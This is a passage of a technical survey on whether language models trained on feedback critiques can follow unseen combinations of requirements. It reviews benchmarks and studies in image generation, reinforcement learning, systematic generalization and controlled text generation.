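Luo and colleagues argue for optimism by analogy with image generators, using the example of a surfing banana. Their pictures came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Google has not published the model's training captions, so outsiders can't tell whether the combination was new to it. One good picture is also weak evidence of how often such requests succeed.

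Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) measured this for an earlier generation of models in *ConceptMix*. They chose an object at random, added k further concepts such as colours, textures, numbers or positions, and had GPT-4o turn the list into a prompt. An image passed only if GPT-4o found every concept in it. Pass rates dropped below 25% at three added concepts and below 10% at four, although DALL-E 3, the best of the eight models, did not struggle until five. In a sample of 1,000 captions from LAION, a popular training set, the average caption contained 2.75 kinds of concept. The models therefore began to struggle at about the point where examples in the training captions became scarce.

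Newer models are much better at simple prompts. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) had people check images made for the original GenEval benchmark, whose prompts mention at most two kinds of object. They judged 93.1% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's images correct. The researchers then built a harder benchmark whose prompts randomly combine three to ten elements (objects, attributes, counts or relations). One ten-element prompt asks for "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants". Across this benchmark, the same model got 84.4% of the elements right but only 31.0% of the whole prompts. On the longest prompts, the average whole-prompt score for four leading models was close to zero.

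Most of that drop may come from separate mistakes adding up. If the model had an 84.4% chance of getting each element right, independently of the others, it would get about 36% of the whole prompts right, not far above the 31.0% it scored. This suggests that the number of elements is the main problem and that odd combinations add little to it, though the calculation is rough because longer prompts may also make each element harder. A banana surfing on the ocean has only about three elements, none of them a count, so the models' success with it is believable but is little evidence of how they would handle longer lists.

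A prompt can be hard because of a strict condition as well as because of the number of elements. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) contains 801 prompts with strict conditions, such as a compass needle that must point at the setting sun or 23 dice that must add up to 131. The best dedicated image model, Nano Banana Pro, met every condition in 23.9% of the tasks that the automatic grader could score. GPT-6 Astra, a language model that draws by writing code, did so in 40.5%. The image model GPT-Image-2.5 improved from 14.9% to 33.0% when another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote its prompts, and a large part of the gain came from tasks that require calculation. An image generator may fail at a combination only because it doesn't work out the details in advance. A language model can do that before it answers, so image results may underestimate how well language models can follow combined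 critiques.

Checking the result also helps. In *EPIC*, Mun, Cho and Ok (2026) turned each GenEval 2 prompt into a list of separate checks, then edited or redrew the image until it passed them all or reached a set limit. This raised the whole-prompt score of FLUX.2-Klein-9B, an open image model, from 34.2% to 71.5%, using an average of 13.6 image generations or edits per prompt. Drawing 32 images and keeping the one with the best overall score reached only 41.6%. These automatic scores tend to be too high. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the same measure gave 44.6%, while human judges gave 31.0%. The method also had no clear advantage on more natural prompts, so its success may depend on requirements that a program can list and check, such as "three red cups" but probably not "candid".

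### When an image generator learns to combine

None of these benchmarks controls what the models saw in training, so they can't distinguish new combinations from familiar ones, but experiments with small models can. Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. At each step the network computes a score, which is the direction to change every pixel to make the image more probable.

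Taking logarithms turns the product formula into a sum, so a developer can combine two conditions by adding their scores and subtracting the score for no condition. *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (2025) proves that this method gives correct images when the data satisfy a criterion called Factorized Conditionals, which roughly means that each concept controls its own part of the picture. In tests that composed up to nine objects, two settings that nearly met the criterion worked at least partly, and one that was far from meeting it failed.

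In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) studied a case closer to FCP, where one network receives all the conditions together and has to learn how to combine them. The networks learned to draw simple scenes with objects at given positions, then had to draw more objects than any training image contained. All the networks were trained on the same images, but their labels gave the positions in different ways. The table lists the largest number of objects each network could sometimes place correctly.

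| Position labels in training | Trained on 1–3 objects | Trained on 1–5 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Grid marking every object | 7 | 10 |
| List of every object's position | 3 | 6 |
| Grid marking one object only | 2 | 3 |
| Grid marking one object only, with a network restricted to local information | 9 | 10 |

The grid and the list both gave the position of every object, but after training on one to three objects, only the network with the grid generalized beyond its training examples. Bradley writes that the network was not guaranteed to learn the compositional structure, because a network can fit such examples in many ways. In the successful networks, unlike the others, the score at each pixel depended mainly on nearby pixels and on the labels for nearby positions. Building this restriction into a network that had failed made it succeed, which is good evidence that locality was the cause.

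This weakens the analogy with critiques. A banana and an ocean mostly occupy different parts of a picture, so a network can handle each almost independently. "Concise" and "cautious" both apply to the whole answer, and each sentence of warning uses up some of the 50 words. A painting style is a better comparison because it affects every pixel. Bradley suggests that such conditions might still separate in the network's internal features, and found some evidence of this in SDXL, a widely used image generator, although they mostly did not separate in its pixels. In *ConceptMix*, DALL-E 3 also scored perfectly when the only added concept was a style. So traits that affect a whole work can combine with others, at least one at a time.

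### Joining pieces of experience

Reinforcement learning has a closer relative of FCP, return-conditioned supervised learning, whose failures researchers have studied for several years. A program trains on recorded attempts at a task, each labelled with its return, the total reward it earned. It learns to predict the action from the situation and the return, and a user then asks for a high return. Goal-conditioned learning works the same way, except that the label is a state the attempt reached. Luo and colleagues themselves compare FCP to inverse dynamics, which means inferring an action from its outcome.

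Goal-conditioned learners are known to be weak at joining pieces of different attempts. Suppose a robot's records include trips from the kitchen to the hall and from the hall to the garage, but none from the kitchen to the garage. Methods based on dynamic programming can find the full route because they learn from the second set of trips that the hall leads to the garage, and use this when valuing the trips that end in the hall. A goal-conditioned learner can struggle because it has no example of going from the kitchen to the garage.

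In *When Does Return-Conditioned Supervised Learning Work for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved in 2022 that return-conditioned supervised learning finds a nearly optimal policy under two main conditions. The returns that users ask for must occur often enough in the data, and the environment must be nearly free of chance. Dynamic programming works under weaker assumptions. The first condition restates the support argument. The second resembles the worked example, because a program asked for high returns will imitate reckless bets that happened to pay off, much as the FCP imitates careless answers that the critic happened to call cautious.

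In *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (2024), Ghugare and colleagues pointed out that joining experience means handling a state and a goal that both occur in the data but never in the same attempt, which is almost the definition of a novel combination. They argued that there is no reason to expect supervised learning to succeed at this, even with huge datasets and models, and it failed on datasets they had built to test it. To create the missing examples, they found recorded trips that passed through nearby places and gave the first trip a goal from the second.

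Later work is more encouraging about size. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz et al., 2025) found that methods that learn only from complete attempts, without passing values between them, could also combine parts of different attempts, and that network size made more difference than the choice of method. These methods estimate how good an action is, whereas an FCP imitates, so the result applies to FCPs only loosely. Still, it makes it harder to argue from theory alone that a large language model must fail.

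Creating missing examples is harder for text. Two trips through the same hall can be cut and joined into a trip that a robot could really make, but a short, careless answer and a long, careful one usually can't be cut and joined into a short, careful one. The developer has to get such an answer from the model or write it. In the worked example, one in twenty of the reference policy's responses is already short and careful, so the developer mostly needs to sample more responses and check both traits well. This works for any pair of traits the developer thinks to look for, but developers will never search for most combinations.

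## Systematic generalization: recombining known parts

Systematic generalization means handling new combinations of known parts correctly. A model that hasn't been prepared for a combination has to rely on what it has learned about the parts. Much of the research uses artificial commands and grammar because they let experimenters control exactly which combinations a model has seen.

The idea of systematic generalization comes from a 1988 argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. They pointed out that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", and called this connection systematicity. They explained this by saying that the mind builds the meaning of a sentence from its parts by rules. The two sentences share their parts and rules, so a mind that can handle one can handle the other. A neural network learns associations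 from examples. It might learn to understand both sentences, but its design equally allows it to learn only one. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that such networks were not plausible models of the mind.

*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) describes two replies to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Some critics say that human thought is less rule-like than the pair supposed, and others that more sophisticated networks can be more systematic. Whoever is right about the mind, Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint applies to the FCP, because its training doesn't guarantee that a model that obeys two critiques separately will obey them together.

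*Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) notes that combinatorial generalization has no agreed definition, and distinguishes combining an object's features in new ways from composing functions or tasks. Combining critiques is more like combining features, since "concise" and "cautious" both describe the same answer. The classic tests, however, mostly chain commands or rearrange sentences.

### Four degrees of novelty

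A request can differ from the training data in several ways, and some are harder to handle than others.

| What is new | Critiques in training | Request |
|---|---|---|
| A pair | "concise and correct"; "cautious and polite" | "concise and cautious" |
| A triple whose pairs are known | "concise, cautious and polite"; "cautious, candid and polite"; "concise, candid and polite" | "concise, cautious and candid" |
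| The number of parts | Many combinations of two or three requirements | Five requirements at once |
| A part | None that mentions candour | "concise and candid" |

The critiques in the second row already have three requirements each, so only the combination is new. A model trained only on pairs would face both a new combination and a new number of parts. The last row is not a novel combination, because the definition requires every part to occur in training. A case between the first row and the last is one where "candid" occurs in training but always by itself. The best-known experiment in the field tested this kind of case.

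### Commands, sentences and questions

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands built from 13 words. Each command has one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP and "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks on some of the commands and tested them on others. Recurrent networks are an older design that reads a command one word at a time. The table shows the best result in each test.

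| Commands held out of training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random 20% | 99.8% |
| All combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| Those that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

The networks did well on commands randomly left out of training, even when most were left out. A network trained on just 4% of the commands got about 93% of the others right, but one trained on 1% got only about 5% right. The networks did much worse on longer action sequences. Giving the best network the number of actions to produce raised its score from 20.8% to 60.2%, so stopping at the wrong point explained only some of its errors.

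In the "jump" test, training included every command built from "walk", "run" and "look", but "jump" only by itself. A person who knew what "run twice" meant would have no difficulty with "jump twice", but the networks almost always failed. They did far better with "turn left" because its action also occurs in commands like "walk left", so training covered it in many contexts. Adding combinations with "jump" to the training data gradually raised accuracy on the remaining ones, to 38.3% with 8 combinations, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. If critiques work at all similarly, training needs to combine a requirement with a variety of others, and many examples of the same pairing won't be enough.

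The errors were also irregular. One network that scored about 90% on the "turn left" test could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". A model that handles a hard combination may therefore still fail an easier one made of the same parts.

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) moved from commands to English sentences, which a model had to translate into logical formulas. The 24,155 training examples had deliberate gaps. For instance, "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", but the test included "The baby liked the hedgehog". There were 21 kinds of gap, with 1,000 test sentences for each. Networks trained from scratch got 96–99% of ordinary test sentences right, but only 16–35% of the gap sentences. Accuracy on the gap sentences also varied by 6 to 8 points between runs that differed only in their random starting point.

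Some of the gaps were harder than others. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes the easier ones as filling fixed templates, such as using "hedgehog" in a position that other nouns have filled. The harder ones need a new sentence structure. For example, training sentences nested one phrase inside another at most twice, while test sentences nested them 3 to 12 times.

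Some of the difficulty of COGS came from the notation of its target formulas. The variables in a formula carry numbers that depend on the positions of words in the sentence, and the model had to reproduce such details. *ReCOGS* (2023) found that three incidental details of the notation had a large effect on scores. A low score could therefore reflect trouble with the notation as well as with meaning.

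Both tests treat an arrangement as either old or new. Keysers and colleagues made novelty a matter of degree with CFQ, a set of questions that a model must turn into database queries, such as which art director of a certain film was a particular person's parent. They call the basic parts atoms and the combinations compounds. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) gives "longest" and "river" as examples of atoms and "longest(river)" as a compound. The measure of novelty is:

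compound divergence = 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ^0.1 · qᵢ^0.9

Here pᵢ is compound i's share of the training data, and qᵢ is its share of the test. The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if no compound occurs in both. Suppose a test is split evenly between "concise and correct" and "concise and cautious". If the training data contains only "concise and correct", the divergence is 0.46. If "concise and cautious" makes up just 1% of the training data, the divergence falls to 0.13. Because the exponent on pᵢ is small, whether a compound occurs in training matters far more than how often.

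Keysers and colleagues then divided the questions so that the compounds differed as much as possible between training and test while the atoms stayed nearly the same. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019), this difference in compounds, called compound divergence, accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy for three network designs, while differences in question and answer length accounted for only 11–22%. *-CFQ* (2020) reports that accuracy also fell as divergence increased in designs made specifically for this kind of generalization. Zhong, Li and colleagues have since applied the method to attributes of ordinary text, such as sentiment and tense, in *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation* (2024).

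### Practice at recombining

Six years after SCAN, Lake and Baroni trained a network that passed the "jump" test. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), gives the network a new miniature language in each training episode. The network sees study examples, such as invented words and the coloured circles they stand for, then has to follow new instructions that combine those words. The meanings change in the next episode, so memorising them doesn't help. Over 100,000 episodes, the network gets better at combining newly learned words. It was a small transformer, the design behind current language models, with about 1.4 million parameters and no components built specifically to handle rules.

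They compared it with 25 people who studied 14 instructions and then answered 10 new ones. The people gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time, and answers sampled from the network were right 82.4% of the time. When an answer had to be longer than any in the study examples, the people were right 72.5% of the time and the network 77.8%. In the most systematic of ten runs, the network made no mistakes when it always gave its best response.

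With a simple version of this training, the error rate on SCAN's "jump" test was 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for the same kind of network without it. On the 18 kinds of COGS test that involve new uses of words, the error rate was 0.87%, compared with 6.08%. But the error rate was still 100% on SCAN's longer sequences and COGS's three kinds of new sentence structure.

The result is strong evidence that a standard network can become systematic, but much weaker evidence that it will be systematic in ways it hasn't practised. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, and they did not test it on the full complexity of natural language. Being as systematic as a person is also a modest standard for reliability, since the people in the experiment got about one answer in five wrong.

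An FCP gets no comparable practice, because its training never sets it a combination it hasn't seen.

### Scale and coverage

Large models might not need special practice. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) tested this idea in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, using artificial tasks built from a set of modules. In the main experiments, each module was a grid of numbers, and several grids were added together to give the weights of a small network. A second, ordinary network had to imitate the small network's behaviour, given which modules were in use. The researchers trained the second network on some combinations of modules and tested it on the others.

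Performance on the unseen combinations improved with the number of training combinations and, given enough data, with the size of the network. The number of training combinations needed for success also grew more slowly than the total number of combinations. Redhardt and colleagues explain this with a proof that a network can approximate every combination using a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. Going from 16 modules to 32 raises the number of possible sets of six from 8,008 to 906,192, which would make memorising every set impractical, but it at most roughly doubles the neurons needed. The proof shows that an efficient network exists, but not that training will find it.

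They repeated the experiments with a task closer to critiques. An agent moved around a grid and had to satisfy up to three of 16 preferences at once. The network reached 92% accuracy on combinations held out of training when it received the preferences as a simple verbal instruction. It reached 82% and 84% with two other, more convoluted ways of describing them.

Scale helped only if the training combinations were connected, meaning that no group of modules occurred solely among themselves. Suppose the training critiques join "concise" only with "correct" and "cautious" only with "polite". Every requirement occurs, but the two pairs have no link. Redhardt and colleagues prove for their main tasks that two different sets of modules can then agree on all the training examples and disagree elsewhere. No learner could tell from the data which set was right. In this example, a third critique such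 as "correct and polite" would provide the link. (A language model may already have such links from its earlier training, so the proof does not show that it would fail.)

The balance of the data also mattered. Performance fell when a few modules were very rare, but not when a few were very common. By analogy, "correct" can appear in nearly every critique without harm, but "candid" has to appear often enough for the model to learn it.

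Experiments with images support the same conclusion. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the amount of data separately from its diversity and found that the diversity of the data, rather than its amount, drove success on new combinations. Two widely used pretrained models, DINO and CLIP, did better than chance but were far from perfectly reliable.

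Older results showed less benefit from making language models larger. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study of translation into formal queries. After fine-tuning, larger models did no better than smaller ones, and sometimes did worse. Size did help when the models received examples in the prompt, but smaller fine-tuned models still beat the larger ones. Those models are now several generations old, but it is still relevant that the benefit of size depended on how the researchers taught the task.

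### Combining skills in ordinary prose

SKILL-MIX (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) is closer to critiques because the model writes free text. Each prompt combines a topic with k skills drawn at random from a list of about a hundred, and the model must write a few sentences that show all the skills. In one example, the model had to write a short text about sewing that used a metaphor, spatial reasoning and self-serving bias. Smaller models struggled with three skills, while GPT-4 did reasonably well with five.

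The researchers argued that GPT-4 must have been producing some combinations for the first time because there are so many. A list of 101 skills has over 79 million sets of five, and pairing each set with one of 100 topics gives about 7.9 billion combinations. The web is unlikely to contain short texts for most of them. This doesn't prove that any particular combination was new, but it makes the overall score hard to explain by memory alone.

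In 2024 Zhao, Kaur and colleagues tested whether smaller models could learn the same ability from examples. They fine-tuned models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on texts by GPT-4 that each combined two or three skills. The models became noticeably better at combining four or five. They also improved at combining skills from categories left out of the fine-tuning. These tests correspond to the last two rows of the table of novelty, a larger number of parts and a new part. However, the pretraining data surely included examples of metaphor and the other skills, so fine-tuning may have taught the models to use several known skills at once rather than anything about the skills it left out.

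This is the most encouraging evidence so far for critiques, because the skills are loosely defined, they must all appear within a few sentences, and practice with small combinations helps with larger ones. But "noticeably better" is far from reliable, and another language model did the grading. Showing a metaphor is also easier than being candid, because a single phrase can be enough for a metaphor, while a candid answer must not mislead in any sentence.

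### Structure or similarity

Some researchers take the successes as evidence that large networks trained on varied data learn how the parts work. Others think networks succeed to the extent that a test resembles the training data.

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence for the sceptics in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*. They trained small transformers on chains of simple operations on letters, such as sorting them or finding the most frequent one, and tested them on new chains. Different chains can have the same effect. For example, sorting a word doesn't change its most frequent letter. Models trained only on final outputs got 70% of the new chains right when each had an equivalent in training, and 4% when none did.

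The 4% figure depends on a strict definition of "new", which counts two chains as equivalent if they give the same output for at least 1% of inputs. When the researchers raised this threshold to 95%, many chains similar to the training chains counted as new, and accuracy on "new" chains rose to 84%. The same kind of model can therefore succeed or fail on a benchmark depending on how strictly "new" is defined.

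Different combinations of critiques can also require nearly the same behaviour. "Concise, cautious and clear" adds a critique to "concise and cautious", but the two probably call for almost the same answers. If a test holds out combinations by their wording, it could make a model look more systematic than it is.

Models that also learned the intermediate result of each operation did much better. They were nearly perfect on new chains of the same length as those in training, although their accuracy fell when operations appeared in unfamiliar positions. A language model that reasons before it answers could also work in steps. It could draft a careful reply about ibuprofen, shorten it to 50 words and check that the warning is still there, rather than produce the whole combination at once. Luo and colleagues' model wrote out its mathematical working, but its training didn't teach it to handle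 a critique one requirement at a time.

Equivalent tasks don't explain all the optimistic results. In Redhardt and colleagues' experiments, every combination of modules gives a different function, so the networks can't have succeeded by finding an exact equivalent. But the modules add together, so tasks that share most of their modules tend to behave alike. Pruthi and colleagues' hardest test used random lookup tables, which replace each letter with another. Changing one table in a chain scrambles the output, and models trained only on final outputs got none of the new chains right.

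Critiques are probably closer to the modules than to the lookup tables. A concise and cautious answer resembles other concise answers and other cautious ones, so similarity to the training data helps. It helps less when the right answer is unlike any given in training under either critique alone. Suppose all the concise answers in training left out the risks and all the cautious ones listed every risk. A good short answer about ibuprofen has to pick the one risk that matters most, which neither set of examples demonstrates.

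The training method also affects how well models handle new combinations. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, which trains a model on scores of its own finished outputs. The supervised models tended to overfit combinations that were common in training, and GRPO did better on unseen ones. The FCP learns by supervised imitation, so it may overfit in the same way. Its online stage might reduce the problem by training the model on its own responses, but it doesn't reward the model for getting a combination right.

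Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz (2026), in *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*, argue that standard networks need a different design because they learn which features occur together rather than the underlying structure. The researchers built a component that stores each property of an object, such as its colour or shape, under its own label. It beat ordinary network layers on combinations held out of training, such as red squares. But they compared only single layers and supplied the properties by hand, so the experiment is weak evidence about large language models, which learn their own features from text.

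### Proving that a combination is new

A test of systematic generalization needs combinations that the model has never seen, and this is nearly impossible to confirm for a model pretrained on the web. Developers seldom publish the training data. Even with full access, a search for the words "concise, cautious and candid" would miss the many short, careful and frank replies on medical forums that nobody described in those words. As Pruthi and colleagues point out, a high score may mean either that the model generalized or that it had seen the combination before.

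One solution is to train a model from scratch on data that the researchers control. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) describes a typical design, with 40,000 artificial facts about 2,000 entities. The model learns every fact individually, but 5% of the facts never appear in training questions that combine two facts. If the model can later answer such questions about the reserved facts, it must have combined them itself. The drawback is that the model is small and has learned nothing else.

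Invented words offer some protection without that drawback. The people in Lake and Baroni's 2023 experiment could not have known what "dax" meant, because the researchers assigned words to colours at random for each person. This works less well for behaviour, because a developer can make up a word for candour but the model will have encountered candour itself many times.

Researchers can also fine-tune a pretrained model on selected combinations and compare it with the original. Pruthi and colleagues did this with Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, which they fine-tuned to predict a program's output. Fine-tuning on some versions of a program clearly improved the model's accuracy on other versions that did the same thing, but helped only slightly with programs whose function was missing from the fine-tuning data. The comparison shows what fine-tuning added, but can't show that a program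 was absent from the pretraining data. Results from a model this small also don't show what the strongest models of 2026 can do.

For critiques, this kind of comparison is the practical choice. A developer can search the critique training data for a combination, remove it, and test the trained model on it. The original model should receive the same words as an ordinary instruction, to show what it could already do. A model that passes may succeed because of pretraining. That won't bother a user asking about ibuprofen, but it should concern the developer because the success may not extend to combinations that are also rare on the web.

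### From commands to candour

The percentages from SCAN, COGS and CFQ don't carry over to behaviours. Most of the models tested were small and started with no knowledge of language, while a modern model has been trained on many careful and candid answers. Each input in those tasks also had only one correct output, whereas a model could answer the ibuprofen question in thousands of ways that are concise, cautious and candid.

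The general findings about training data are more likely to carry over, since they recur in experiments with commands, images and artificial preferences. Each requirement needs to appear with a variety of others, the combinations need to be linked by shared requirements, and rare requirements need enough examples. A developer can't work out from these findings how many critiques are enough, because the number of combinations needed ranged from a few dozen to thousands, depending on the task.

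Behaviours are much harder to grade than SCAN answers, which a program can check action by action. Even the exact answer key in COGS turned out to distort the scores, and "candid" has no answer key. A human or model judge may be more lenient about an unusual combination or may not notice that something is missing. For example, a model that loses its candour under a new combination of critiques may give a short, polite and careful answer that leaves out the danger to the kidneys, and a judge who doesn't already know about that danger will probably pass it.

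## Behaviour combinations held out of training

The most direct tests of the second premise, that requirements keep their effect in new combinations, use ordinary prose. Researchers fine-tune a language model on texts with known attributes, such as sentiment, topic or length, and leave out some combinations. They then ask the model to write texts with the missing combinations. These attributes are simpler than "candid", but the researchers know exactly which combinations the fine-tuning texts contained.

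### The compositional gap

The usual measure in these studies is the compositional gap, the relative fall in success from combinations seen in training to combinations held out of it:

G = (A_seen − A_new) / A_seen

Here A_seen is the accuracy on seen combinations and A_new the accuracy on new ones. For example, the Fyelp dataset in CompMCTG, the benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, consists of restaurant reviews labelled with a sentiment, a cuisine, the writer's gender and a tense. A model trained on half of the possible combinations got 69.22% of the attributes right on that half and 65.31% on the other. The gap is (69.22 − 65.31) / 69.22 = 5.65%.

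### Three ways to hold combinations out

CompMCTG has four datasets of reviews. Fyelp has the most combinations, since 2 sentiments × 5 cuisines × 2 genders × 2 tenses make 40. Zhong and colleagues split each dataset in three ways:

- Hold-Out removes a single combination, so a model trains on 39 of Fyelp's 40. The researchers repeat this until every combination has had its turn.
- ACD, short for attribute compound divergence, trains on half of the combinations. It applies the measure of novelty from CFQ to pairs of attributes, and picks the halves so that pairs common in one are rare in the other.
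- Few-Shot trains on as few combinations as possible while still including every attribute. On Fyelp that means five, one for each cuisine.

They tested ten methods. Four train one model on texts labelled with all their attributes (joint training). Two learn each attribute separately and merge the results. Two use a classifier to influence which tokens the language model chooses, without changing the model itself. The last two are LLaMA-2 and ChatGPT, each prompted with five examples. The table gives the percentage of requested attributes that a classifier found in the text, averaged over the four datasets, first for seen combinations and then for new ones.

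| Method | Approach | Hold-Out | ACD | Few-Shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | Joint training | 78.9 → 75.1 | 77.8 → 70.0 | 77.9 → 65.9 |
| Contrastive Prefix | Joint training | 83.8 → 80.4 | 81.2 → 69.8 | 79.9 → 57.6 |
| DCG | Joint training | 79.7 → 76.7 | 78.4 → 67.7 | 78.9 → 59.3 |
| CatPrompt | Joint training | 64.0 → 60.3 | 60.5 → 48.3 | 62.5 → 46.2 |
| Distributional Lens | Separate training | 84.8 → 55.6 | 85.5 → 49.5 | 87.8 → 51.5 |
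| Prior | Separate training | 73.6 → 49.9 | 78.2 → 50.1 | 85.2 → 51.7 |
| PPLM | Classifier | 41.1 → 40.6 | 42.3 → 39.6 | 43.1 → 40.2 |
| Fudge | Classifier | 59.4 → 42.1 | 57.2 → 41.5 | 58.0 → 40.9 |
| LLaMA-2 | Examples in prompt | 62.6 → 40.8 | 63.0 → 42.1 | 62.8 → 43.0 |
| ChatGPT | Examples in prompt | 56.6 → 49.2 | 57.1 → 49.8 | 56.6 → 49.5 |

CTRL is the method most similar to the FCP. It puts codes for the attributes in front of each training text and fine-tunes the model, here the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 Medium, to predict the text. Its accuracy on new combinations fell steadily as training covered fewer of them, and its gap in the hardest split was 15.3%. Fewer combinations also meant fewer training texts (8,750 instead of 68,250 on Fyelp), but this is unlikely to have caused the drop, because accuracy on seen combinations hardly changed.

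The two methods with separate training show that a model can learn each attribute well and still fail to combine them. Distributional Lens got nearly 88% of attributes right on the combinations in its Few-Shot training data, more than any other method, but 51.5% on new combinations.

Fudge's failure on held-out combinations provides little evidence about the product formula for combining critiques, which multiplies separate judgements of each attribute. Fudge does multiply the language model's probabilities by a classifier's, but Zhong and colleagues gave it one classifier with a separate output for each whole combination. The outputs for held-out combinations were never trained on a positive example.

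The results for LLaMA-2 and ChatGPT are also hard to interpret. The prompts used arbitrary codes such as "cuisine-0" instead of words. For a seen combination, all five examples matched the request, so the model could imitate them without knowing what the codes meant. For a new combination, the examples came from across the training data, and the model had to work out what the codes meant, which it wouldn't need to do if a user wrote an ordinary word such as "concise".

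The gap depended heavily on how the researchers chose the held-out half. On Fyelp, CTRL's gap was 5.65% under ACD but near zero when the halves were random. A random split leaves nearly every pair of attributes in the training half, so only the full set of four is new to the model. For example, four of the 40 combinations contain both negative sentiment and Mexican food, and a random half includes at least one of them about 95% of the time. A developer who tests a model on a random sample of new critique combinations could similarly miss a weakness.

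### Guessing and joint success

A small gap can mean that a method never worked. Averaged over Hold-Out and ACD, PPLM had the smallest gap of the ten methods, at 3.7%. But it scored between 39.6% and 43.1% on these four datasets, where random guessing would score about 41%. Fudge and LLaMA-2 also fell to roughly the level of guessing on new combinations. In Few-Shot, CTRL lost 15% of its score, which was about 32% of its margin over guessing.

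Accuracy in CompMCTG is also measured per requirement, so the share of texts with every attribute right was lower. *The Illusion of Control* (Bing and Shao, 2026) lists CTRL's accuracy on held-out Fyelp combinations by attribute: 87.9% for sentiment, 66.6% for tense, 59.7% for gender and 59.0% for cuisine. The average is 68.3%. The share of texts with all four right can't be higher than 59.0%, and it would be about 21% if the errors were independent.

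Bing and Shao ran the same tests on newer models. Their method gives each attribute its own part of a short numerical code that influences the model as it writes. With Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy on Fyelp was 81.7% on the 39 seen combinations and 76.1% on the one held out. When half of the combinations were held out, accuracy on those was 69.5%. GPT-2 with 124 million parameters did worse, with 67.7% on the 39 seen combinations and 55.2% on the one held out. Larger models may well do better still, but by the same independence estimate, Llama's text for its single held-out combination would show all the requested attributes at once only about 32% of the time.

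### Commands and conversations

In *PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation*, Zhang, Glass and He (2022) directly measured how often a model met both requests in a command. They fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on news articles, each preceded by a written command for a topic and a length, except that the commands for one topic, such as sports, never mentioned length. They then asked the model for sports articles of a given length, and repeated the experiment with each of the other topics.

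The model met both demands 59.3% of the time, compared with 61.2% for a model trained on every combination. On Yelp reviews, with sentiment in place of topic, the rates were 53.7% and 54.7%. These results are encouraging for the FCP, which also learns by next-token training on texts preceded by a description. But the test was easy, because each length still appeared in training with all the other topics.

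New wording lowered the joint rate more than new combinations did. When the commands followed sentence patterns absent from training, the joint rate fell to 50.5% on news and 25.0% on reviews, even though the model had trained on all the combinations. Free-text critiques vary much more than these commands, so an FCP trains on more phrasings but can also encounter more unfamiliar ones.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a version of Fudge with a classifier that judged whether a text fitted the whole command. On news, its joint rate was 91.4% when it had seen every combination in training, much better than plain fine-tuning, but only 54.8% on new combinations. On reviews, the rate fell from 64.0% to 4.6%. A developer who compared the two methods only on familiar combinations would have chosen the one that did worse on new ones.

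In conversation, accuracy on new combinations can fall much more for one attribute than for another. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Seen to Unseen*, trained models to reply with a given emotion and a given dialogue act, such as asking a question. They trained on 18 combinations of emotion and act and tested on six others. The CTRL model's accuracy fell from 71.3% to 67.3% for emotion, but from 43.2% to 33.5% for the act, a relative fall of 22%.

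DCG, a method that Zeng and colleagues designed for recombination, lost less than half a point on either attribute with the same split. This makes it more likely that CTRL had learned the training combinations too closely, and less likely that the six new combinations were just harder. However, CTRL produced the right act more often than DCG on familiar combinations (43.2% against 39.1%), so part of DCG's smaller gap comes from a lower starting point.

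### A learned "and"

*Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 15 behaviours that a program can check, covering the answer's language, word count, capitalisation and number of sentences. A steering token is a trained vector that replaces a written instruction in the prompt, while the model's own parameters stay the same.

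Training has two stages. The first trains a token for each behaviour to replace a written instruction. The model answers a question with an instruction such as "Answer in Spanish" in the prompt, and training adjusts the token until the model gives nearly the same next-token probabilities with the token instead. The second stage keeps the behaviour tokens fixed and trains another token, "and", to combine pairs of them, such as Spanish and 10–50 words. Four behaviours never appeared in the second stage: German, title case, 70–90 words and three sentences.

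The table shows joint rates for Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, averaged over every order of the behaviours. "Familiar" behaviours are the 11 used in the second stage.

| Method | Pairs of familiar behaviours | Pairs with an unfamiliar one | Triples of familiar behaviours | Triples with an unfamiliar one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens side by side | 81.3% | 62.1% | 59.6% | 33.2% |
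| Tokens joined by the ordinary word "and" | 82.9% | 66.4% | 68.8% | 47.1% |
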